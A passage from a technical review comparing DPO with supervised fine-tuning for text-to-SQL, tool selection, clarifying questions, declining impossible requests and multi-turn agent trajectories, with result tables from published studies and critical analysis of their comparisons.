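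| Inventing a table or column | 14 of 59 | 28 of 102 |
| Using the wrong tables | 12 of 92 | 11 of 69 |
| Breaking SQL syntax | 2 of 14 | 2 of 15 |
| Returning the wrong format | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

Across all types, DPO fixed 145 of 634 errors with reasoning and 86 of 643 without it. It introduced 72 new errors with reasoning and 62 without. (The query-only counts imply a gain of 1.6 points, not the 0.2 in the main results, so they may come from a different checkpoint.)

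Reasoning helped most with details that are easy to overlook. For example, the model counted chemical bonds of a certain type when the question asked for molecules, which can contain several such bonds. Reasoning also helped with joins, where two tables may connect only through a third. If the model writes out how the tables connect before it starts the query, DPO can correct mistakes at that step.

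Syntax errors were the exception, with DPO fixing two in each version. This isn't surprising, since an explanation of which tables to join doesn't cover a missing space between a keyword and a table name. Format errors also had a lower fix rate with reasoning, but there were too few to draw a conclusion. The reasoning model started with more invented names, and DPO removed 28 but added 19.

### ExCoT and fresh pairs

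The same pattern appeared in a much larger model. In *ExCoT*, Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B at Snowflake, a data company. GPT-4o wrote up to 32 solutions per training question without seeing the correct query, and the researchers ran them all. They used the correct solutions for SFT and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for a first round of DPO. They then ran two more rounds of DPO with on-policy pairs, sampling new solutions from the latest model each time.

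The three output formats compared were the query alone, the query with short reasoning, and a longer format that splits the question into sub-questions. The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD.

| Output | SFT | DPO on GPT-4o's solutions | DPO on the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 62.03 | Not reported | 59.97 |
| Short reasoning | 58.54 | 64.39 | 65.12 |
| Sub-questions | 58.14 | 66.30 | 68.51 |

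Reasoning again lowered the SFT score, and DPO more than made up for it. Query-only DPO scored 2.1 points lower than SFT on BIRD and 2.0 points lower on Spider. Zhai and colleagues describe it as a small improvement, but they compare it with the model before SFT.

Part of the gain with sub-questions came from more queries running at all. The first round of DPO raised the share of valid queries from 91.2% to 98.5%. If the newly valid queries were correct as often as the others, they would account for more than half of the 8.2-point gain in that round. The two on-policy rounds added another 2.2 points with no change in validity, so that improvement must have come from the content of the queries. In the query-only model, DPO made more queries valid but fewer correct, so query-only DPO can fail in ways other than the broken SQL that Liu and colleagues saw.

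Fresh pairs helped, but three on-policy rounds alone reached only 67.08%, compared with 68.51% when the first round used GPT-4o's solutions. The number of pairs also fell, from over 2,000 at the start to about 560 by the third on-policy round, because a question that the model always gets right provides no rejected output. Later rounds brought smaller gains or made the model worse.

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether the two solutions in a pair should be similar. With GPT-4o's solutions, the most similar pairs gave 61.99%, random pairs 64.08% and the least similar 66.30%. With the model's own solutions, the most similar pairs gave the best result, 67.21%, but random pairs were less than a point behind. It is therefore not safe to assume that near-identical pairs are always best, especially when another model wrote them.

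Neither group compared DPO with further SFT on the model's own correct solutions, so these experiments don't show how much of the gain depends on the rejected outputs. As with the randomly sampled weather calls, DPO's average first step on random on-policy pairs for a question points in the same direction as SFT on the correct samples. Later steps can differ, as can steps on pairs chosen for similarity.

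### LitE-SQL

Piao, Lee and Park (2025), in *LitE-SQL*, used DPO to improve accuracy without written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SFT, then with DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen query. The second stage raised accuracy from 58.21% to 60.56% on BIRD and from 83.56% to 84.35% on Spider.

The model learns something different from their pairs, which rank a query that runs above one that fails, whether or not the first returns the right records. The customer count in the `Orders` example would pass. The prompt also includes a failed query and its error message, so the model practises repairing mistakes. In use, it can try again after an error.

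The improvement therefore reflects DPO, extra supervised learning and retries together, and Piao and colleagues don't measure the effect of each. They acknowledge that the method doesn't fix queries that run but join the wrong table. They obtained their headline score of 72.10% on BIRD by giving the model the correct tables and columns in advance, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.

### Newer text-to-SQL training

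Most researchers have since moved to reinforcement learning. *EXPO-SQL* (2026) notes that most recent methods use GRPO and only some use DPO, and the November 2026 survey by Dave and colleagues lists ExCoT as its example of DPO. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) used SFT and then reinforcement learning to train a 31-billion-parameter model that can run trial queries and look up stored values before answering. It scored 74.32% on BIRD's development set, which put it first among single models in August 2026. Agentar-Scale-SQL, which generates many candidate queries and selects among them, scored 81.67% on BIRD's test set.

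*COAL-SQL* (2026) points out that GRPO has no successful query to reinforce when every sampled query for a question is wrong. DPO has the same limit.

At 7 billion parameters, DPO was still competitive with GRPO in 2025. In *ReEx-SQL*, Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO. The model scored 60.8% on BIRD with ordinary reasoning and 63.4% when it could run queries while reasoning. Liu and colleagues' DPO version of the same model also scored 63.4%, without running any queries before it answered. The training data differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

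## Choosing a tool, filling its arguments and knowing when not to call

A text-to-SQL model always has to write a query, but an assistant with tools must decide which tool fits the request, what values to give it, whether to ask the user for something first, and whether to call anything at all. DPO has added little to SFT in choosing tools. The case for DPO is stronger when a model has to ask for missing information or decline to call a tool. In one controlled comparison, further SFT improved both skills but ruined the model's ordinary calls, while DPO left those calls intact.

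### Describing the tool that a request needs

A model can pick a tool from a list in its prompt, but this becomes impractical with hundreds of tools. In *RaTA-Tool*, Mattioli, Turri and colleagues (2026) instead trained two Qwen2.5-Omni models, which accept text, images and sound, to describe the tool they need. The description is a short JSON record of what the tool takes as input, what it does and what it returns. An embedding model turns this record into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the system selects the tool whose stored description has the closest vector.

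The tools were 920 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mattioli and colleagues kept 94 out of training and tested only on requests for those, so memorising the training tools did not help.

For SFT, they used descriptions that another model had written from each tool's documentation. They then built preference pairs from the SFT model's own attempts:

1. The model writes five descriptions for each request, one with greedy decoding and four with other search or sampling settings.
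2. The retrieval system ranks all the tools against each description.
3. The description that ranks the right tool highest becomes the chosen output.
4. One of the other four, picked at random, becomes the rejected output. If all five descriptions give the right tool the same rank, the researchers drop the request.

This is a sensible use of preferences because the rank measures how well a description finds the right tool. SFT instead rewards a model for matching the wording of one reference description, although many others would find the same tool.

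The table shows how often the system found the right tool, in percent, on 4,343 test requests.

| Model | Training | Text only | With an image | With audio | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | SFT | 71.0 | 55.7 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| 3B | SFT, then DPO | 71.6 | 56.1 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| 7B | SFT | 69.3 | 58.8 | 83.7 | 67.7 |
| 7B | SFT, then DPO | 71.6 | 57.1 | 83.7 | 69.1 |

Nearly all the improvement from training came from SFT, which raised both models from about 28% to about 68%. DPO added 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. Replacing an older embedding model with a newer one added 14.5 and 19.4 points after SFT. The larger model's gain from DPO amounts to about 60 requests, and its accuracy on requests with images fell.

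The way the pairs were made may have limited DPO's gain. Suppose four of the five descriptions rank the right tool first and the fifth ranks it seventh. The chosen output is one of the four good descriptions, and there is a 75% chance that the rejected one is equally good. Requiring that the rejected description rank the right tool lower than the chosen one does would prevent such ties. Mattioli and colleagues also didn't try further SFT on the best descriptions, so the small gain may not depend on the rejected ones.

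### Two studies of small models

Two papers on small models come up in discussions of DPO for tool calls, but neither compares it with SFT.

In the older study, *Improving Small-Scale Large Language Models Function Calling for Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Manduzio, Galatolo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B attempt 15 problems 1,000 times each by calling functions step by step. Six were logic problems, such as checking whether an actor appeared in a film, and nine came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A program sorted the attempts into correct and incorrect, and the researchers used DPO to train Mistral-7B on random pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at nine of the 15 problems.

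Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 99.8% on the two remaining logic problems and from 4.9% to 5.5% on the four remaining maths problems. The baseline was Mistral-7B with no further training. SFT on the correct attempts might have done just as well, and six problems are too few to say much about tool use in general.

The *TinyLLM* paper by Haque and colleagues describes turning SFT data into preference pairs by using the existing correct response as the chosen output and having the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama write the rejected one. They trained a model on pairs from ALFRED, a dataset of household tasks, but give no scores for it. The results in the paper, including the best overall BFCL score of 65.74%, are for models that other developers had already released, so no reported results support their statement that DPO improves stability. The pairs may also be too easy, because a better model would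 rarely make TinyLlama's mistakes.

### Asking for missing details and declining impossible requests

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, used DPO to teach a model to ask for missing details, such as the city in a weather request, and to decline requests that no tool can meet. They describe a conversation as a path through five states:

1. The conversation has just started.
2. It is clear which tool to use, but some required values are missing.
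3. The tool and all its required values are known.
4. The assistant has called the tool and is waiting for the result.
5. The result has arrived, and the assistant can report it.

The right path depends on the request. If the user supplies all the needed values, the conversation should skip the second state. If any are missing, the conversation should stay in the second state until the assistant has them all. If no tool fits, the assistant should decline and remain in the first state. A preference pair contrasts the right path with a wrong one for the same opening request.

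| Opening request | Chosen conversation | Rejected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies everything | The assistant calls the tool at once | It asks needless questions, or declines |
| Leaves something out | It asks, then calls | It guesses some or all of the missing values, or declines |
| Has no suitable tool | It declines | It calls a tool anyway, with or without asking questions first |

The researchers started from Glaive conversations in which the user had supplied all the necessary details. GPT-4 Turbo removed some of these details from the opening request and added the questions and answers needed to recover them. To create impossible requests, the researchers deleted the right tool from the assistant's list. This gave 16,794 pairs, of which only 1,129 involved an impossible request.

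The chosen and rejected conversations nearly always differ in length. Asking a question adds a turn, so the chosen conversation is longer when something is missing. When the right response is to decline, it is shorter. Plain DPO adds up the log-probability changes over all the assistant's turns, which lets the longer conversation dominate the margin. Jung and colleagues use a weighted sum instead:

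$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t w^c_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^c_t \mid s^c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^c_t \mid s^c_t)} - \beta \sum_t w^r_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^r_t \mid s^r_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^r_t \mid s^r_t)} - \rho\Big)$$

Here *a_t* is the assistant's turn *t*, *s_t* is what it responds to, and *c* and *r* mark the chosen and rejected conversations. The weights *w* add up to 1 in each conversation and decrease with each turn. With the paper's settings, a two-turn conversation has weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and a three-turn conversation has weights of 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24.

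Setting the constant ρ to 2 raises a pair's starting weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.88. The weight falls to 0.5 only once the weighted margin, multiplied by β, reaches 2.

### What happened to ordinary calls

Jung and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on FunctionChat-Bench, a Korean benchmark scored from 0 to 1. As a control, they gave the SFT model more SFT on the chosen conversations alone, which most studies of DPO for structured output don't do.

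| Training | Correct calls | Asking for missing details | Declining impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| SFT, then more SFT on chosen conversations | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| SFT, then DPO without the weights or ρ | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| SFT, then full DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.914 | 0.972 | 1.000 |

(The 94.8% and 91% in the paper's abstract are fractions of GPT-4o's scores, not accuracies.)

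The benchmark is small. Its scores are consistent with 70 tests of calls, 36 of missing details and 23 of impossible requests. If those counts are right, full DiaTool-DPO handled ten more requests with missing details than SFT did, but only two more impossible ones. The extra SFT reduced the number of correct calls by 27 out of 70. That drop is too large to attribute to chance in the test questions, but each result comes from a single training run.

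Jung and colleagues think the extra SFT failed because it never contrasted asking with calling. A shortage of calls in the data can't fully explain the failure, because the assistant calls the tool immediately in about 47% of the chosen conversations.

Another possible cause is that the extra SFT moved the model too far from what it had already learned. DPO limits this through the reference model. Lowering β, which weakens the limit, also made the model worse at calls, as did raising ρ. If drift was the cause, mixing the original SFT data into the extra training might have prevented the damage. The researchers didn't test that, so the experiment shows that DPO beat one particular SFT recipe.

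In one of their examples, which illustrates the score for missing details, a user asks to convert dollars to euros without giving an amount. The SFT model calls the tool with an invented amount of 1,000, while the DPO model asks how much to convert.

The gain in asking for missing details carried over to two of Kakao's own models, but the gain in declining impossible requests did not. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for missing details rose from 0.694 to 0.833 after DPO, while the score for impossible requests fell from 0.913 to 0.826. In the 3.1-billion-parameter model, the score for missing details rose from 0.750 to 0.833, and the score for impossible requests stayed at 0.826. The preference pairs included few impossible requests, which may be one reason declining did not improve.

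DPO also couldn't replace SFT. Without SFT first, the three models' scores for correct calls were between 0.029 and 0.357.

FunctionChat-Bench supplies the correct conversation up to each turn it scores, so these results don't show whether a model would recover from its own earlier mistake. Other researchers have since built similar pairs. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the preferred response either admits that a tool is missing instead of inventing a call, or makes a correct call instead of refusing needlessly. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) follows SFT with DPO on 1,150 pairs, each comparing two decisions at the same point in a task.

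### Calls that the model could do without

Unneeded tool calls, such as a web search for a fact the model can already state correctly, take time, cost money and can lower accuracy.

In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. The model generated its own training data by answering questions from GSM8K and TriviaQA. For SFT, they kept every correct answer, whether or not the model had used a tool. For DPO, they kept questions that the model got right with access to tools and wrong without it, and paired the two responses.

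The next table gives percentage accuracy on the test questions and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the model called a tool. NQ-Open consists of questions people typed into Google, and PopQA of questions about obscure subjects.

| Questions | No tools allowed | Tools, no training | Tools, SFT | Tools, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.5 | 75.0 (14.5) | 78.9 (7.3) | 73.9 (17.3) |
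| GSM8K | 63.2 | 58.4 (10.3) | 61.3 (4.6) | 57.1 (11.2) |
| NQ-Open | 41.1 | 38.3 (16.9) | 40.6 (7.9) | 37.8 (18.5) |
| PopQA | 31.6 | 33.1 (37.0) | 35.3 (35.5) | 33.5 (38.0) |

SFT beat DPO on all four sets, by 1.8 to 5.0 points. It also made the model more selective about calling tools. Calls fell by about half on the three sets where having tools had lowered accuracy, but hardly changed on PopQA, where tools helped. Keeping only correct answers in the SFT data was enough to teach this, without any labels marking a call as unnecessary.

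DPO clearly did worse than SFT here, but its training pairs could not teach the model when not to call a tool, because the response with access to tools was preferred in every pair. Applying DPO after SFT reversed some of SFT's gains. The call rate on TriviaQA validation questions went back up from 6.6% to 15.1%, and accuracy fell on all four sets.

SFT has the same problem when its data is one-sided. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only on correct answers that used a tool, the call rate on TriviaQA validation questions rose from 14.5% to 67.0%, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%.

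In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) made preference pairs that favoured fewer calls to a Python interpreter on maths problems. They first measured how often each model could solve a problem without the interpreter, using 1,024 attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems that it solved unaided more than 90% of the time.

The preference pairs came from 1,024 sampled solutions to problems from the GSM8K training set. In each pair, the chosen solution made few tool calls (none or one, for example), and the rejected solution to the same problem made many. After DPO, the average number of calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model whose earlier reinforcement learning had left it calling the interpreter very often. Average accuracy rose by about 1% and 3%, respectively.

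On the GSM8K test set, ReTool-32B's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2% while its calls dropped from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem. The results on AIME, a much harder maths competition, are less consistent. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 questions and rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 questions, although Zeng and colleagues describe the method as improving accuracy across the benchmarks. Each competition has only 30 questions, so neither change is strong evidence. Still, training on pairs that always favour fewer calls could plausibly lead a model to skip the interpreter on problems where it needs one.

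The number of calls can vary by degree, so in theory DPO could train a model to make even fewer calls than its chosen examples do, just as it may have gone beyond its chosen examples with the Reddit summaries. Zeng and colleagues didn't run SFT on the solutions with few calls, so they don't show whether this advantage over SFT matters in practice.

It may also be possible to cut calls without training the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of six models just before they responded. It predicted whether each model would fail without a tool, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.89 and 0.96 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). They then used the prediction to write the opening of the response, such as a sentence stating that no tool is needed. This reduced calls by 38% and accuracy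 by 1.7%.

Asking the models to use tools sparingly worked worse, because it also suppressed necessary calls. The classifier's success suggests that the models already contain most of the information needed to decide whether to call a tool. If so, training has to change how they act on that information, which is easier than teaching them something new. Either SFT or DPO might do this.

### Would enough refusals in the SFT data do the same?

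Suppose the user hasn't named a city, and the model can only guess one or ask, with a single logit for each option. SFT on an example of asking and DPO on a preference pair push in the same direction, because making asking more likely necessarily makes guessing less likely. The rejected guess therefore adds no information about which way to move. The two methods still differ in strength, since DPO keeps pushing hard against guesses once they have become rare, while SFT's push fades.

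A model can ask the user for a missing city in many ways, so much of the SFT loss on a question may come from its phrasing and not from the decision to ask. DPO has the same problem because a question and a tool call have almost no text in common, so very little of the effect of wording cancels when DPO compares them.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, came closest to testing the idea directly. Their benchmark has four kinds of response: calling a tool, asking the user a question, saying that the request is impossible, and answering directly, which is always wrong because every request needs a tool. They compared ordinary tool-use SFT with adding examples of asking and declining, either to the SFT data or as preference pairs after ordinary SFT. For the preference pairs they used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO that also takes into account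 how much better one output is than the other.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for BFCL's irrelevance prompts and its prompts that need a call.

| Model | Training | When2Call | Irrelevance | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary SFT | 47.8 | 41.1 | 57.9 |
| 4B | SFT with asking and declining | 67.8 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| 4B | Ordinary SFT, then RPO | 69.1 | 77.4 | 54.0 |
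| 8B | Ordinary SFT | 49.1 | 36.3 | 62.2 |
| 8B | SFT with asking and declining | 68.2 | 61.0 | 57.5 |
| 8B | Ordinary SFT, then RPO | 70.0 | 78.1 | 62.5 |

On When2Call itself, adding the right examples to SFT produced more than 90% of RPO's improvement. Most of the original weakness therefore came from a gap in the training data. RPO was better on BFCL's irrelevance prompts, by 9.9 and 17.1 points, and did less damage to ordinary calls.

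This agrees with DiaTool-DPO, where SFT also taught the model to ask and decline but reduced correct calls. The drop was much smaller here, at 6.2 and 4.7 points. Ross and colleagues had tried different data mixtures and found that two examples of calling for each example of asking or declining worked best. The balance of the SFT data therefore probably explains part of the difference.

The comparison isn't quite fair to SFT. Half of the RPO pairs had a correct call as the chosen output and, as the rejected one, the same call with a required value missing, a wrong value, or one of several calls left out. Ross and colleagues added these pairs to protect the model's ability to make calls. RPO's better score for correct calls may come from these added pairs and not from the preference loss.

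Those damaged calls also provide some evidence on filling in arguments, which few of these experiments examine separately. Compared with ordinary SFT, correct calls fell by 3.9 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.3 for the larger. They should have risen for both if training on pairs of right and wrong values had made the models better at choosing the right ones. The pairs may have offset losses caused by learning to decline, but there is no sign that they made the arguments more accurate than SFT alone did.

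## Comparing complete sequences of tool calls

DiaTool-DPO compared short conversations, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls before it finishes a task. Often the only reliable check is on the final result, such as whether the agent cancelled the right order. The simplest way to use that check in DPO is to pair a complete successful trajectory with a failed one. Agents trained this way have usually beaten the SFT models they started from. In two comparisons from 2026, most of the improvement came from finishing more tasks or succeeding more consistently, and in one, further SFT made the agent as consistent as DPO did.

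### Which tokens count

A trajectory alternates between messages that the model writes and results that tools return. Let *a_t* be the model's message at turn *t*, *o_t* the tool's reply, and *s_t* everything that came before the message. The probability of the whole trajectory τ is then

$$p(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \; \prod_t P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The tools behave the same way whichever model calls them, so the second product is identical for the trained model and the reference model. It cancels from their ratio, which leaves

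$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The margin is this sum for the chosen trajectory minus the same sum for the rejected one.

Developers mask the tool results in both trajectories, as they do in SFT, so that DPO doesn't train the model to predict them. Kakkar and colleagues use the same mask in reinforcement learning, partly to stop their model from memorising the contents of the training databases.

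In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO-style losses to models that solve maths problems with a code interpreter. The main change they needed was masking. They labelled whole trajectories by the final answer alone. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.5% after SFT to 83.9% with preference learning.

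Masking doesn't quite make the original DPO derivation work for agents. Solving the same penalised objective over several turns gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_t \big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

*V*(*s*) is the optimal model's expected penalised reward from situation *s*. The term *V*(*s*₁) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a pair, as log *Z* did. The last sum measures luck, or how much better each tool result turned out than expected. It is zero for a calculator, which always returns the same result for the same input. But if a web service sometimes times out, the luck doesn't cancel, and DPO rewards or penalises the model for it. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) accepts that no loss can optimise the objective exactly in such changing environments.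 Its loss, DMPO, gives later turns less weight, much as DiaTool-DPO does. *SDPO* (2025) disputes DMPO's derivation.

### One label for many steps

DPO raises the probability of every message in the chosen trajectory and lowers that of every message in the rejected one, all with the same weight. Suppose that in the rejected trajectory, an agent looks up a customer, lists the customer's orders, reads the cancellation policy, cancels the wrong order and reports that the job is done. The first three steps were fine, but DPO makes them less likely too. The two effects on these steps would offset each other exactly only if the chosen trajectory began with the same three messages, word for word, as with the shared opening of the two weather calls.

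Comparing complete trajectories can give DPO a weak signal about which steps were wrong. If a task takes ten steps, each with a 5% chance of going wrong, and any mistake ruins the result, about 40% of trajectories fail. The average failed trajectory contains 8.75 correct steps and 1.25 wrong ones, so seven-eighths of the steps that DPO pushes down in failed trajectories are correct. Correct steps appear slightly more often in successful trajectories, so DPO still favours them on average, but it takes many pairs to distinguish this small difference from noise.

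Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it uses a single reward at the end. *TACO* (2026) explains that GRPO reinforces a tool call whenever the trajectory ends correctly, whether or not the call helped. *PORTool* (2025) warns that a model can even unlearn calls it needs. One way to avoid this is to compare trajectories only where they diverge. Tang (2026) does this with 161 pairs in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*.

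### ETO

The practice of pairing an agent's failures with successes goes back to exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on expert trajectories.
2. Have it attempt each training task once.
3. Compare the final reward with the expert's, and make the better trajectory the chosen one. Drop the task if the rewards are equal.
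4. Train with DPO, then repeat from the second step with the new model.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld for school science experiments and ALFWorld for household tasks. The table gives the average reward out of 100. The third column shows the results of SFT on the expert trajectories combined with the model's own successful ones.

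| Test | SFT | SFT with own successes | PPO | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 62.9 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new variations | 67.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

ETO beat the extra SFT by 2.2 to 10.7 points. Most chosen trajectories were probably expert ones that the model had already seen in SFT, so ETO added few new correct examples. It added failed trajectories and also concentrated training on the tasks that the model had failed. Song and colleagues didn't try repeating SFT on the expert trajectories for just those tasks, which would have separated the two effects. PPO's poor results on ALFWorld are weak evidence of how current reinforcement learning would perform.

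Repeating the cycle helped only at first. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and later declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after each of the next two the model performed worse than it had after SFT. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories.

ETO also depended on SFT. Without prior SFT, DPO on the model's own attempts at WebShop lowered the reward from 17.9 to 12.5. SFT on the model's successful attempts instead raised it to 48.4, and DPO after that added another 2.8 points.

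The researchers acknowledge that ETO treats a failed agent as if it had been wrong from the first step. They tried comparing single actions on WebShop instead, but the reward fell to 8.3 with the original settings and reached only 62.8 with gentler ones. They suspect that the final reward was a poor measure of each action's quality.

The pairs can be made without expert trajectories. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter SFT model attempt each of 602 command-line tasks twice, and preferred whichever attempt passed more of the task's checks. Even the preferred attempt could fail the task. Training on these pairs with DMPO improved the model's results on the command-line benchmarks Terminal Bench 2.0 and Terminal Bench Pro.

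### FinTrace

The training set that Cao and colleagues built alongside their FinTrace benchmark contains 8,196 trajectories in which a language model answers financial questions using tools that return company accounts, share prices and similar data. Each question comes with a pool of 30 tools, including every tool the trajectory used. Half of the other tools have descriptions similar to those of the used tools, so the model may have to choose between a tool for income statements and one for income statement growth. The rest are random.

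The researchers trained a model with SFT on part of the data, then had it attempt the queries in the other part using the real tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each attempt with the existing reference trajectory, with the two presented in random order. The researchers kept a pair only if Claude judged the reference better, so the chosen trajectory always came from the original data and the rejected one from the model being trained.

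They trained two Qwen3 models this way and had a model grade the final answers from 1 to 5. At 8 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly lower than SFT (2.35 against 2.52). At 32 billion, it scored clearly higher (2.71 against 1.93), and the share of unfinished trajectories fell from 43.9% to 5.8%.

SFT had raised the share from 32.1% in the base model, so about 12 of the 38 percentage points of the fall reversed that increase. The other 26 were an improvement on the base model.

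Most of the gain in answer score also comes from finishing more often. Under the grading instructions, a missing answer scores 1. If every unfinished trajectory got that score, the finished ones averaged about 2.66 after SFT and 2.82 after DPO. By this estimate, roughly four-fifths of the gain came from reaching an answer more often, and the rest from better answers.

The way the pairs were made may explain why DPO had this effect. If the 32-billion-parameter SFT model failed to finish about as often on the preference queries, a large share of its rejected trajectories had no answer, whereas the reference trajectories had one. DPO would then have trained the model directly against this common failure, as it did with looping transcriptions.

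### Did model size make the difference?

Cao and colleagues argue that the results differ because the larger model's greater capacity let it learn more from the preference pairs, but the evidence for this is weak.

The 32-billion-parameter model performed unusually poorly after SFT, scoring 0.59 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter model despite its greater capacity. DPO therefore had much more room to improve the larger model.

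The SFT settings were also very different:

| SFT setting | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Passes through the data | 15.9 | 7.2 |
| Examples per update | 24 | 64 |

If both models used the same SFT data, the smaller one received about six times as many SFT updates, at a fifth of the larger model's learning rate. Their DPO settings were almost identical. The different outcomes may therefore be due more to how SFT changed each model than to how well each could learn from preference pairs.

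In an earlier version of the paper, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, which is close in size to the smaller model, and DPO was slightly better than SFT. The share of trajectories with the lowest score for choosing relevant tools was 5.1% after DPO and 7.6% after SFT. Answers were hardly better, with 5.5% scoring at least 3 after DPO and 5.1% after SFT. The model and settings were different, so this doesn't disprove the capacity explanation, but a model of about this size can evidently benefit somewhat from DPO.

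The limits of seven turns and 28,000 tokens per model could also matter, because some unfinished trajectories might have reached an answer with more room. If SFT had taught the larger model to look up more data before answering, it would have hit the limits more often. Training both models with the same SFT settings and testing them with higher limits would be a fairer test of capacity.

It is also unclear what DPO contributed beyond additional training, because the DPO models had seen correct trajectories for a second set of queries that the SFT models had not seen. A comparison with SFT on those chosen trajectories would show whether the rejected ones were needed.

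### Sequent-Prover

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The agent translates the question into formal statements, runs Z3, reads the result and corrects its translation if necessary.

In one test question, a tenant will rent a flat only if the deposit is below $1,500, but the deposit is at least the monthly rent of $2,000. The agent must decide whether the claim that he will rent it is true, false or uncertain. This takes two checks, one with the claim added to the premises and one with its opposite added. An untuned 4-billion-parameter model ran only the check with the opposite, found no contradiction and answered "uncertain". The trained model ran both, found that the claim contradicted the premises and correctly answered "false".

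Another model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, wrote the training trajectories, usually three for each problem. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

- Gold trajectories reached the right answer and included a meaningful formal translation on which Z3 gave a verdict.
- Silver trajectories reached the right answer with weak formal support.
- Rejected trajectories had a wrong answer, never finished or failed in some other way.

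SFT used the 10,785 Gold trajectories. DPO paired a Gold trajectory, as the chosen response, with a Silver or Rejected trajectory for the same problem. Both methods masked Z3's output. The hard negatives came from the Silver group, which had only 464 trajectories, compared with 2,995 in the Rejected group. None of the pairs was on-policy, so DPO trained the agents to avoid DeepSeek's mistakes, which may not have been their own.

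Ganguly and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen model on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. The table gives percentages, except for the average number of Z3 calls per attempt.

| Model | Training | Accuracy per attempt | Right at least once | Right all four times | Z3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 | 4.10 |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 | 2.78 |
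| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 | 2.52 |
| 9B | None | 94.8 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 3.41 |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 2.54 |
| 9B | SFT, then DPO | 97.7 | 99.8 | 93.4 | 2.34 |
| 27B | None | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 1.90 |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 1.86 |
| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.58 |

The SFT and DPO models solved nearly the same problems. At 4 billion parameters, both solved 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved another 25 and SFT alone another 8. The corresponding counts were 13 and 8 for the 9-billion-parameter model, and 7 and 0 for the largest. (Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so four attempts also leave room for a lucky guess.)

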